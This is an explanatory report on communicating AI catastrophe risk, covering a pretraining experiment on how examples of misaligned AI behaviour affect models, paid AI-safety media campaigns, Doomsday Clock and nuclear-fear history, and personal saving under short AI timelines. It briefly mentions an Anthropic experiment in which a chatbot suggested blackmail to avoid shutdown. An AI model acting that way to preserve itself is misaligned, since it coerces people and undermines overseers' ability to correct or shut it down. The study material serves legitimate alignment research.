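| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The bad examples had a small effect, and only in situations like those in the documents. A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so a rate of 51% doesn't show a general preference for misbehaviour. Each version had only one training run, because pretraining is expensive, so a difference of 6 points could partly be chance.

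Removing AI material had a larger effect, but the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including general discussion of AI and science fiction about machines such as HAL 9000. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement, if any, came from removing safety researchers' warnings of doom.

Companies train models further after pretraining to make them helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues did this too, and told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. On the article scenarios, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had seen good examples. But the model that had seen bad examples throughout pretraining now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away. Bad examples added only near the end of pretraining,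 however, had a lasting harmful effect.

The experiment tested small models on multiple-choice questions, so nobody knows how far the results apply to the most advanced systems or to what they do in practice. But it gives writers little reason to keep quiet about AI risk. Adding examples of good AI behaviour worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and many of those examples described an AI that considered the harmful action and then rejected it. Developers can add such examples themselves, even late in pretraining, though doing so lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

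An individual writer also has very little influence on the training data. The artificial bad examples came to about 5.5 billion tokens, roughly a million 4,000-word essays. A p(doom) differs from these examples because it doesn't describe how an AI behaves. The worry applies more to detailed stories in which an AI deceives its makers and wins.

### Paying people to spread the message

Some AI safety groups have decided that candour from researchers reaches too few people, and they now pay online creators to talk about AI. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, got about 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with another creator got 1.6 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

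The Frame Fellowship trained 11 creators in San Francisco from January to March 2026. They had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could mean jobs as well as catastrophe. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, the organisers' account, reports more than 260 pieces of content and an estimated 7 million views in eight weeks.

The Future of Life Institute has spent more widely, funding 30 projects through its *Digital Media Accelerator*, which planned to spend $100,000 a month. The institute tells applicants on the programme's page that AI companies are "recklessly racing unchecked". Its *AI Narrative Project* (2026) is a separate $250,000 grant to interest storytellers in AI safety. In February 2026 the institute also launched a campaign for AI regulation that could cost up to $8 million and would begin in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and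 North Carolina (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*).

Creators' need for viewers affects which true things they stress. Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped at first. He then found another detail in the research paper and replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but people who saw only the title might have thought an AI had killed someone.

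Creators can also leave out extinction. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships. Talking about jobs is honest if the creator cares about jobs. Soares would object if the creator, or the group paying the creator, sees the issue mainly as a way to win support for preventing extinction.

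Silence can make an opinion look rarer than it is, and sponsorship can have the opposite effect. Someone who sees the same warning from five apparently independent creators may not realise that one organisation paid for all five. Hank Green, whose SciShow ran the ControlAI episode, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone, though he took the opposing views seriously. His viewers could easily have assumed he was more worried.

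Supporters of the AI industry do this too. Build American AI, a non-profit linked to a political fund backed by technology investors and executives, reportedly paid influencers to praise American AI and warn about China. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* reports that some posts carried advertising labels but didn't always make clear who was paying. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) counted more than 80 influencers who had probably been paid to share mostly pro-industry articles, including attacks on "AI doomers", usually without disclosing the payment. Model Republic inferred most of these payments, and it is linked to the Midas Project, a critic of AI companies.

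Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy thinks money on both sides has polarised the subject, so policymakers either embrace or resist AI safety, and AI's effects on civil rights get too little attention. We can't tell from the view counts whether she is right, or whether the videos led anyone to support a law.

### Being honest without causing despair

The researcher could give the senator conditional probabilities, such as a 20% chance of catastrophe if governments require independent safety tests and 60% if they don't. This would be better than giving him only the 40% figure or a lecture on bioweapons, because he would see why his vote matters. She should give these figures only if she believes them, since inventing a hopeful condition would be as dishonest as inventing a low number.

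If she doubts her figures, she can give a range and explain what it means. "Between 25% and 90%" might mean that she can't decide how hard alignment is, or that the answer depends on what governments do. The senator can do something about the second kind of uncertainty. A range also makes it harder for her to treat the danger as tiny with one audience and enormous with another. Soares complained that vague phrases such as "extreme risks" allow this.

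She can also recommend a compromise, if she says what she would prefer. For example, she could say that she wants an international halt, doesn't expect one soon, and supports the senator's bill on safety tests as a useful step. If she wants companies to stop but distrusts every existing proposal for making them stop, she can say that. The senator would then know that she can support a modest bill and still think the danger is serious.

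An expert who has given a senator her estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe might speak more gently to a frightened student, wait to be asked for a number, and spend most of the conversation on what the student could do next. If the student does ask, she should give the same number she gave the senator. She could add that other experts disagree with her and that the student doesn't have to solve the problem alone, both of which are true. If she knows of nothing useful the student could do about AI, she can admit it and still suggest turning off the news and getting some sleep.

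## The Doomsday Clock, nuclear fatalism and the anti-nuclear movement

Long before anyone published a p(doom), scientists who warned the public about nuclear war had to decide how frightening to be. Their best-known warning is the Doomsday Clock, a clock face on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. It belongs to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded in 1945 by Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists who had worked on the first atomic weapons.

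### What the Clock shows

The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the Clock for the cover of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1947, with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. She chose the time for its look because "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. Popular Science's *What the heck is the Doomsday Clock* places the Clock somewhere between an art project and a scientific measurement.

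Until 1973, the Bulletin's editor decided when to move the Clock's hands, according to Lifehacker's *How the Doomsday Clock Works* (2018). A board of experts now reviews the setting every year and consults a group of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. The Clock tracked only nuclear danger until 2007, when the Bulletin added climate change. The board now also considers biological threats and AI.

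The table gives some of the settings, with the Bulletin's main reasons for them.

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | Starting position |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Treaty ending atmospheric nuclear tests |
| 1984 | 3 minutes | Near-collapse of talks between the superpowers |
| 1988 | 6 minutes | Treaty banning intermediate-range missiles |
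| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War and cuts in long-range weapons |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear and climate dangers, made worse by disinformation |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Rivalry between major powers and failing cooperation |

The Doomsday Clock was furthest from midnight in 1991, according to CBS News' *"Doomsday Clock" moves to 85 seconds to midnight*. Its closest setting is the latest, 85 seconds, which the board announced on 27 January 2026 in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*. The web page for the magazine's November 2026 issue still shows that setting.

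The Clock is a symbol, and no formula connects its setting to the chance of a war. The hands are 12 times as close to midnight as in 1991, but that doesn't mean the board thinks catastrophe is 12 times as likely. Because the Clock gives neither a probability nor a deadline, nobody can check it against events. It also misses short emergencies. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, perhaps the closest the world has come to nuclear war, the hands stood at seven minutes to midnight. The crisis ended before the Bulletin could react, and when it next moved the hands, in 1963, it moved them away from midnight.

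### The charge that alarm breeds fatalism

Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's first editor, said its purpose was "to preserve civilization by scaring men into rationality." The psychologist Steven Pinker quoted this in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and called the Clock a propaganda stunt that doesn't track objective measures of nuclear safety. He pointed out that the hands were further from midnight in 1962 than in 2007, a much calmer year.

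Pinker's larger complaint was that constant talk of doom makes people fatalistic. If humanity is finished anyway, he asked, why would anyone give up fossil fuels or press governments to change their nuclear policies? He cited a survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked so grim that they had to focus on looking after themselves and those they loved.

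The survey gives his argument less support than this suggests. Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, who conducted it, found that about half of respondents agreed with the statement about looking after themselves, but almost 80% agreed that people need to transform their worldview and way of life to create a better future. Many must therefore have agreed with both. People who expect disaster can focus on their families and still want political change.

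The Bulletin intends the Clock as a metaphor and a call to action, not to spread fear, according to UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026). The hands have moved back eight times, so the Clock does not present catastrophe as inevitable. The Bulletin's president, Alexandra Bell, told CBS News that whenever the hands had moved back, scientists had been working on solutions and the public had been demanding action.

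The 2026 announcement also proposes remedies for governments. For example, it calls on the United States and Russia to resume talks on limiting their arsenals, and on nuclear-armed states not to resume explosive testing. It tells ordinary readers only that they "must insist" that leaders act. In terms of the fear and efficacy research, the announcement tells readers that effective remedies exist but gives them little to do themselves.

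Anders Sandberg, a researcher on threats to humanity, has criticised the Clock for combining so many dangers that people may feel paralysed. The Clock may also have little room left for new warnings. When the hands moved by a single second in 2025, the Bulletin had to explain that even one second indicated extreme danger. Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* remarked that hardly anyone reads the Bulletin, although the Clock gets plenty of attention, so most people probably hear the Clock's time without hearing the remedies the Bulletin proposes.

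Neither Pinker's survey nor the Bulletin's history reveals what hearing about the Clock does to people.

### Numbness or indifference

In 1962 the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. Many told him they had quickly stopped feeling anything, although they could see the dead and injured around them. Lifton called this psychic numbing. He later argued that people who had never experienced a nuclear attack were numbing themselves to the prospect of one.

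A 1981 editorial in Physics Today suggested that something similar was happening to physicists. They understood nuclear weapons better than anyone, and an informal sample of the magazine's readers agreed that the danger was imminent, yet physicists were doing less about it than in earlier years. The editorial praised the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, then in internal exile, as an exception.

Psychic numbing is as hard to identify as fear control, because people who suppress terror give the same survey answers as people who feel none.

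Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies dating back to 1945, most of them surveys of American adults. She found that people expected a nuclear war to be horrific but thought it fairly unlikely within ten years. People in a Pittsburgh survey put the lifetime chance at one-third on average, and people in Chicago put it at one-half. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. Fiske returned to the subject in *American Psychologist* in 1987.

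Together, these answers imply that a typical person saw roughly a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. But most people seldom worried about it, and most did nothing about it. In one survey 77% supported a freeze on nuclear weapons by both superpowers, yet few Americans signed a petition, wrote to a politician or gave money to a campaign.

Fiske compared the average American to a friend of hers who had cancer and a one in three chance of dying from it. The friend believed she couldn't change her odds. She said she was afraid when people asked about it, but otherwise carried on with her normal life. Some called her brave, and others said she was in denial.

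Inaction has simpler explanations than numbing. Most people pay little attention to politics and do nothing political beyond voting, whatever the issue. Fiske also found no evidence that people expected their actions to affect the risk of war. Someone who puts that risk at one-third and thinks people like them can't change it may stay calm without suppressing any fear.

A survey by Hamilton and colleagues, which Fiske describes, found several outlooks among people who thought nuclear war likely or quite possible. The researchers' "hedonists" thought the danger justified enjoying life now. The "altruistic fatalists" thought nobody could prevent a war but that people should work for the good of humanity in the meantime, and they reported little anxiety. Fatalism about one danger therefore doesn't have to make people selfish or idle, though it did lead this group to work on something other than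 preventing war.

### Who became an activist

Many of the activists in these studies had only written to Congress and donated some money, but even that was unusual. Fiske found that they thought about nuclear war often, for several minutes a day. They pictured burning buildings and people screaming, whereas most Americans imagined destruction in the abstract. They also believed that citizens working together could make war less likely. Their families and friends tended to support their activism.

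In some studies, activists reported more worry and anger than other people, but less hopelessness. Some research also found that they thought nuclear war was more likely, though other research didn't. People can evidently give nuclear war a high probability and still have hope if they think the outcome depends on what they do.

Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared activists with survivalists, who built shelters and stored food. Both groups thought nuclear war relatively likely. Survivalists believed that people could survive a war but not prevent one, while activists believed the opposite. Each group did what it thought would work, so similar forecasts led to political activity in one group and preparations for survival in the other.

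These studies can't show that confidence turned people into activists. Joining a campaign may have made people more confident, because they met others who shared their goals and sometimes saw results. Thinking about nuclear war every day could likewise be a cause or an effect of campaigning against it.

### "Scared stiff — or scared into action"

The communication researcher Peter Sandman, who was active in the movement, and JoAnn Valenti turned this research into advice for campaigners in *Scared stiff*, a 1986 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They argued that most inactive people were numb, in Lifton's sense, rather than apathetic or terrified, and that frightening them further would only make them more numb.

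The article questioned a speech, known to insiders as the "bombing run", in which Helen Caldicott described what a nuclear warhead would do if it exploded where her audience was sitting. Caldicott, a paediatrician who had revived Physicians for Social Responsibility in 1978, gave the speech around the country, and thousands of activists traced their involvement to it. But someone interrupted one performance to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?", and by 1984 the group's executive director thought the speech's time had passed.

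Reviews of the research at the time found that more frightening messages worked better. Sandman and Valenti replied that most of the experiments involved topics such as brushing teeth, which people cared too little about to begin with. Describing the horrors of house fires may persuade a homeowner to buy a smoke alarm, they argued, but it doesn't help someone whose house is already burning.

They recommended four remedies for numbness: anger, love, hope and action. Anger at the people responsible for the arms race directs attention outwards. Love for particular people and places gives campaigners something to protect. Hope requires both goals that people can achieve soon and a believable picture of a world without nuclear weapons.

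They thought action was often the best place to start, because people adjust their beliefs to fit what they have done. Petition collectors had noticed that people were more willing to read a leaflet after signing than before. They therefore recommended a first step that was easy and public and felt effective, followed by steps of moderate difficulty, so that newcomers didn't have to choose between a major commitment and dropping out.

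Sandman and Valenti admitted that part of their case was a "wager". Researchers had rarely tested messages on very frightened people, partly for ethical reasons. The later meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues did not find that fear appeals backfire on average, but it also covered few messages about dangers on this scale. A rise in small public actions also does not guarantee a rise in more demanding ones, as the gloomy climate message showed.

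But their practical advice doesn't depend on the theory of numbing. People who do nothing because they are suppressing terror need a task they can believe in, and so do people who are calm but think nothing they do will matter.

### Saving less for a future that might not come

Even people who took no political action might have changed their private plans, for instance by saving less. Suppose that someone thinks there is a probability h each year of a war that would make their savings worthless. A dollar invested for T years at an annual return r is then worth on average

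(1 − h)^T × (1 + r)^T.

A 50% chance of war within ten years corresponds to a risk of about 6.7% a year. If war would make savings worthless, they would have to earn more than 7% a year just to keep their expected value. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) reports that many people thought war was this likely. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war in the next ten years was at least 50%. By 1989 the share had fallen to 29%.

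In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1986) concluded that Americans saved less when the threat of nuclear war seemed greater. Using postwar American data, he added a measure of the perceived threat to a standard equation for predicting the saving rate. The measure was either the setting of the Doomsday Clock or the amount of press coverage.

A second study, Slemrod's *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990), compared 19 rich countries using data from 1981 to 1984. After adjusting for other influences on saving, it found that a 10% increase in the share of people who thought a world war likely was associated with a fall of 4.1 percentage points in the net private saving rate. That is a very large effect for a danger that Fiske's evidence suggests most people rarely thought about.

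In a 1993 article in the *American Economic Review*, Bruce Russett and Slemrod studied individuals, using telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who reported more fear of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing down their savings. They also planned to save less relative to their current saving. The relationship held after adjusting for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

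The national data are weak evidence. The Clock moved only 11 times between its creation and 1984, so nearly four decades of data provide few separate tests. Inflation, pensions, taxes and the age of the population also changed over that period, and any of them could have altered saving. Figures that drift over time also tend to look related when they aren't. In 1974, Clive Granger and Paul Newbold generated pairs of unrelated random series and, using standard tests, found a "significant" relationship in about three-quarters of them.

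The Clock is also a poor measure of public fear. A few editors or experts chose its setting, and most savers probably didn't know it. Under the theory, Americans should have saved more after the Clock reached 17 minutes to midnight in 1991, but their personal saving rate fell for most of the next 15 years. A booming stock market and easier credit may have hidden an effect of peace on saving, so such data can't settle the question.

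Comparing 19 countries avoids the problem of drift, but the countries may differ in other ways that affect saving. According to the proposal for the 1990 surveys, published on Grantome, Americans were unusually likely to expect nuclear war and also saved unusually little. National attitudes to debt or differences in pensions could explain the low saving even if fear of war had no effect. The proposal described the earlier evidence as supportive but not conclusive.

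The surveys of individuals are better evidence, because the people questioned shared the same government, interest rates and news. But they still can't show that fear reduced saving. People who live mainly for the present may save little and also give gloomy answers about the future. The timing may matter too, since a recession began and Iraq invaded Kuwait between the April and October surveys. The individual data make it plausible that fear modestly reduces saving, but the size of the effect is unknown.

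### From fallout to the Freeze

*From Activism to Apathy* (1984), by the historian Paul Boyer, describes the rise and fall of an American movement against nuclear weapons before the 1980s. An American test in 1954 spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and brought illness and death to Japanese fishermen. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and by 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, was turning up in wheat and milk, so parents had reason to worry about what their children were drinking even if no war came.

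In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and the anti-nuclear movement faded. The superpowers moved their tests underground and built more missiles. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Boyer attributed the apathy partly to a belief that the risk had fallen and partly to other causes, including the Vietnam War, which drew activists' attention away. The treaty may have reassured people too much, because it ended the danger of radioactive fallout in their milk while the arms race continued.

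Protest returned when relations between the superpowers worsened. In 1980 the researcher Randall Forsberg wrote a short appeal asking the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The appeal led to the Nuclear Weapons Freeze campaign. Voters in three districts of western Massachusetts approved a freeze that November, on the day the country elected Ronald Reagan president. In March 1982 more than 150 Vermont town meetings endorsed the freeze.

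By then the mass media were describing the danger in detail. In 1982, Time's *Living with Mega Death* counted the superpowers' warheads and warned that a full exchange might extinguish life on Earth. On 12 June, a crowd marched to a rally in New York's Central Park. Organisers and many historians put its size at about a million, although police estimates at the time were lower. That autumn, voters approved the Freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot.

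The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution for a nuclear freeze in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one that October. Reagan opposed a freeze throughout, and in 1984 he won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Millions of people had wanted a freeze, but for most of them it didn't decide their vote.

### The Day After

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Supporters and opponents of the Freeze both expected the film to change public opinion, so researchers questioned people before and after the broadcast. Fiske reviewed the results from national surveys, local samples and college classes.

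People thought about nuclear war more after the broadcast, and became more pessimistic about food, shelter and medical care after an attack. Some studies found that they also worried more. The increase in attention faded after several weeks. It also appeared among people who hadn't watched the film, so the enormous publicity probably caused much of the effect.

Multiple studies found that viewers did not change their views on arms control or defence spending, their estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war, or their belief that they could affect it. The White House, Congress and newspapers did not receive a flood of letters, though some people called a free telephone number for information or contacted anti-nuclear groups. A 1970 study of a film about Hiroshima and Nagasaki had similarly found that viewers became more anxious but did not change their policy views.

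Fiske's explanation was that making people think about a danger strengthens whatever response they already had. Reagan's reaction fits this. After an advance screening, he wrote in his diary that the film had left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war. A Freeze campaigner could have concluded from the same film that deterrence was the problem.

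Most people already favoured a mutual freeze, so the film might have had little room to change opinions. It also focused on the aftermath of an attack and included nothing about what viewers could do to prevent one. The studies are therefore good evidence that one frightening broadcast without a remedy does little to increase political action. They can't show what the same film would have achieved if it had included a request to do something specific before a vote.

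### Did protest affect arms control?

In December 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a whole category of missiles. In its history of the Clock, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists credits the two leaders with achieving the treaty but claims that public opposition in Western Europe inspired it.

The timing gives this some support. In November 1981, a month after hundreds of thousands of people had protested in Bonn, Reagan first offered to cancel the planned American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union removed its own. In April 1982, as the Freeze was spreading, he began to say that nobody could win a nuclear war and nobody must ever fight one. Talks on long-range weapons opened that June. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argued in a 1998 book that protest had helped push several American presidents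 into negotiations.

But the protesters didn't win most of their immediate demands. NATO installed the missiles in late 1983, and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks. The breakthrough came after Gorbachev took power in 1985. The Soviet economy was struggling, and he had a strong interest in reducing military competition. Reagan's supporters argue that the new missiles gave the Soviet side a reason to bargain, and that the treaty therefore succeeded because governments had resisted the protesters.

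These explanations are partly compatible. Protest could have made Western leaders more willing to offer talks, while Gorbachev's arrival made an agreement possible. The first effect is plausible because elected leaders had to respond to voters and to Congress. It is much harder to show that the treaty would not have happened without the protests.

### When fear became protest

Fiske found that Americans' beliefs about nuclear war had changed very little in four decades, even as large movements grew and declined. That counts against the idea that people protest whenever they become frightened enough. But Gallup figures suggest that expectations of war fell sharply in the later 1980s, as protest was declining. Fear probably helped the Freeze campaign, but the campaign also had other advantages that *The Day After* lacked.

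Forsberg's proposal called for a freeze by both superpowers. Most Americans supported a mutual freeze but opposed a unilateral one, so the proposal let people object to the arms race without seeming to give in to the Soviet Union. It was also simple enough that voters could support it without knowing anything about missile design or being able to judge the details of a treaty.

Local organisation then gave people something to do. A resident of a small Vermont town could speak at a meeting, vote and hear the result the same day. The vote gave them no extra power over Soviet missiles, but they could see that it had counted towards something. Town meetings, churches and professional groups also put worried people in touch with each other, and Fiske's review found that activists tended to have this kind of support.

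Visible allies made the campaign harder to dismiss. Doctors explained what a nuclear attack would do to hospitals. Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced the Freeze resolution together, and in 1983 the American Catholic bishops called for a halt to the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons. Officials in Reagan's administration also helped the campaign by talking about surviving a nuclear war, which made people angry with them.

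Historians can identify these conditions only in hindsight, from a few movements, so they can't say how much each one mattered. AI campaigners would also face different obstacles. In 1982 two governments controlled nearly all the world's nuclear warheads, whereas many companies build AI today. Many of the people whose support a campaign needs also use AI every day. The public had seen photographs of Hiroshima, but AI campaigners have no precedent to show them for an extinction caused by AI.

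Even favourable conditions didn't sustain the Freeze for long. By 1985, according to Sandman and Valenti's *Scared stiff*, many of the millions who had joined could no longer put their hopes in it. Some found other ways to campaign, and others went back to doing nothing.

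## Saving, study and children under short AI timelines

Most people who hear an alarming forecast have little influence over AI, but they still have to decide whether to pay into a pension. By September 2026 the general press was discussing this question, in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). The question is most pressing for people with short timelines, who expect AGI or something more capable within a few years.

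In *You will be OK*, Barak advises ignoring catastrophes you can't affect when choosing a career. That advice doesn't settle how much to save, because money you keep for old age is useful only if the world doesn't end, while you can enjoy money you spend this year either way.

### How much to keep for later

Suppose that a person has wealth W and no other income, and divides life into two equal periods, now and later. They will survive to the later period with probability s, and they keep a share k of their wealth for it. They care equally about both periods and have logarithmic utility, which means that a 10% rise in spending adds the same amount to their wellbeing whether they are rich or poor. If savings earn nothing, they should choose k to maximise

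ln((1 − k)W) + s × ln(kW).

An extra dollar is worth 1/((1 − k)W) now and s/(kW) later. The best choice makes these equal, so

k = s/(1 + s).

| Chance of surviving to the later period | Share of wealth to keep for it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 1% | 1% |

A single 10% risk of catastrophe hardly changes how much a person should save. Even someone who puts the risk at 80% should keep a sixth of their money, because surviving with nothing would be terrible.

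Expected future wages can affect how much someone should save more than the risk of dying does. If a person has wealth W, a probability s of surviving to the later period, and expects to earn y then, the best amount to save is (sW − y)/(1 + s), or nothing if that is negative. Someone with $100,000 who is certain to survive and expects to earn $40,000 later should save $30,000. If they then decide that AI has a 15% chance of killing everyone and will otherwise take their job, they should save about $46,000, because the lost wages outweigh the added risk of dying.

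High investment returns make saving more rewarding, but they also mean that a smaller sum will pay for a comfortable old age. With logarithmic utility and no later income, the two effects cancel. For people who care more about keeping their spending steady, the second effect is stronger. With an even chance of survival and a standard measure of risk aversion set at 2 instead of 1, the best share to save is 41% if savings earn nothing and 26% if they quadruple. So someone who expects an AI boom may reasonably save less.

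Parents have an extra reason to save, since their children would need the money if a parent died in an ordinary accident. Extinction would kill the children too, so the risk of it makes saving for an inheritance less worthwhile, as it does other saving.

People with extreme forecasts should also consider that they may be wrong. Someone whose own reasoning gives a 0.1% chance of survival would save only 0.1% of their money. If they give 10% weight to experts who put the chance of survival at 90%, their overall estimate rises to about 9%, and they should save 8%.

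For many people, pension rules will matter more than any of these calculations. Americans who withdraw money from a retirement account before the age of 59½ usually pay a 10% penalty as well as income tax. But some employers add a dollar for every dollar an employee contributes, which more than covers the penalty, so an employee who expects to need the money in five years may still gain by contributing.

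### Do people who expect to die sooner save less?

*YOLO* (Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle, 2019) compared people's beliefs about their own deaths with their saving. According to an earlier draft, the researchers asked about 5,000 Americans at six ages from 28 to 78 how likely they were to live another one, two, five or ten years.

Young people underestimated their chances of survival. One draft by Heimer and colleagues gives the example of a 28-year-old man who has a 99.4% chance of living another five years but puts it at 92.8%. The survey suggested that young people think of death in terms of rare events such as plane crashes and overestimate how common those are. Older people overestimated their chances of reaching a great age.

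When the researchers put these beliefs into a standard model of lifetime saving, the young saved 26% less than with accurate beliefs, and retirees spent their savings 27% more slowly. The model also matched data on actual spending much better than with accurate beliefs.

The 26% comes from a model, but the survey answers also linked mistaken beliefs about survival to differences in saving, even after adjustments for attitudes to risk, cognitive ability and social and economic background. Like the evidence on saving and fear of nuclear war, this can't prove that the beliefs caused the differences in saving. Heimer and colleagues thought it would be unethical to change people's beliefs about their own deaths in an experiment.

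The young man in the example saw a 7% chance of dying within five years. Hubinger's estimate of 10% over a decade is about 5% over five years, so a forecast that shocked the public is about as large as the error many young people already make about their chance of dying. The forecast should have little effect on their saving if the danger passes after the decade. If the same 10% risk returned every decade, a 28-year-old would have a 66% chance of avoiding catastrophe until age 68, and the two-period model would recommend saving 40% instead of 50%.

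But people may not apply a published figure to their own lives. Half of the respondents received accurate survival statistics for people of about their age and sex, and their beliefs hardly differed from the other respondents'.

### Six researchers and Elon Musk

In November 2026 Business Insider asked six AI safety experts how their fears had affected their finances. The table draws on two accounts of the interviews, one in Mint and one in the Greek newspaper Ημέρα, *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026).

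| Person | Forecast | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century, unless humanity changes course | Pays in the maximum |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime, mostly in the next 2 to 20 years | Plans much as he otherwise would |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% chance of extinction within a decade | Has paid in nothing for about ten years |
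| David Krueger, head of the non-profit Evitable | Over 50% chance of extinction, possibly within five years | Spends no time planning for it |
| Adam Gleave, head of the research group FAR.AI | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more |
| Andreas Kirsch, formerly of Google DeepMind | Extinction possible; a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 quite likely within five years without adequate precautions | Has not changed his plans |

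Yampolskiy has the highest p(doom) but saves as much as he can, so the number alone is a poor guide to what these people do. This is partly because their estimates cover different periods. If the yearly risk were constant, Yampolskiy's 99.9% over a century and a 50% risk over a decade would both come to about 6.7% a year. Either would leave a 25% chance of surviving another 20 years, and the best choice under the two-period model would be to keep a fifth of one's money for that time. Soares's estimate is somewhat above 50%, and neither man has said that the risk is constant, but they may disagree about the next 20 years much less than their figures suggest.

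Yampolskiy gives a different reason for saving. He says that a 99.9% risk leaves a 0.1% chance of survival, and he would rather not be poor if he survives. A 0.1% chance would justify saving very little, so his long timeline is a better reason to save. He can also afford to save, since he is comfortably off and avoids luxuries. He refuses to invest directly in the laboratories that build advanced AI.

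Soares's behaviour is just as hard to interpret. In *What does it do to your daily life to believe all of this?*, a page on their book's website, he and Yudkowsky write that neither of them is paying into a retirement account, but that this "isn't very informative" because they could retire tomorrow and be financially fine. Soares's decision in 2014 to accept a third of his previous salary to work on AI risk is a better sign of his priorities.

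Gleave fears for his wages because he expects that superintelligent AI could eliminate many jobs. He therefore saves more and has put part of his money into companies that would profit from an AI boom, such as the memory chip makers Micron and SK Hynix. About half stays in broad global share funds. The AI shares are a kind of insurance, since they should do well if his salary disappears. If AI matters less than he thinks, he will lose money on them but will have many years of work to earn it back.

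Mowshowitz saves partly for his family's security. Kirsch can see why some researchers have stopped saving but wouldn't recommend it, because the future is very uncertain and people can still influence it. Business Insider warned that the six don't represent the field. In January it had also interviewed seven experts on personal finance and AI, who said people should keep saving even if AI transforms the economy.

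Elon Musk has argued against saving for the opposite reason. He expects AI, robotics and energy to create such abundance that ordinary retirement savings become unnecessary, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*. He said so in January 2026 and again in October. Olivia Mitchell of the Wharton School's pension research centre objected that greater wealth from AI may not reach everyone, according to the Swedish report *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen* in Dagens PS.

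In the two-period model, extreme abundance has the same effect on saving as extinction, because extra savings make no difference in either case. Someone who sees a 50% chance of abundance for all, and otherwise an ordinary old age with no wages, should still save a third of their money. Saving nothing makes sense only if they are almost certain that abundance will come and that they will share in it.

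### Betting on the end of the world

Critics sometimes ask why people with a high p(doom) don't get rich by betting on it. Such a bet amounts to a loan, because nobody could collect winnings after extinction. The pessimist has to receive the money in advance and repay it if the world survives.

Yudkowsky has a bet of this kind with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan gave him $100 in 2017, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still here in 2030. This is like borrowing at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Extinction would cancel any other loan too, so whatever his p(doom), Yudkowsky would do better to borrow from someone who charges less. The bet is therefore better evidence that he is sincere than that such bets are a way to make money.

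Borrowing a fortune isn't practical either. Soares and Yudkowsky point out that no bank would lend to people who plan to spend everything on warning the world or on luxuries and expect to be dead before repayment is due. They refuse to lie by inventing a business plan. An ordinary mortgage also works badly as a bet, because repayments start at once. In the first ten years of a 30-year loan at 5%, the borrower pays about 65 cents for every dollar borrowed.

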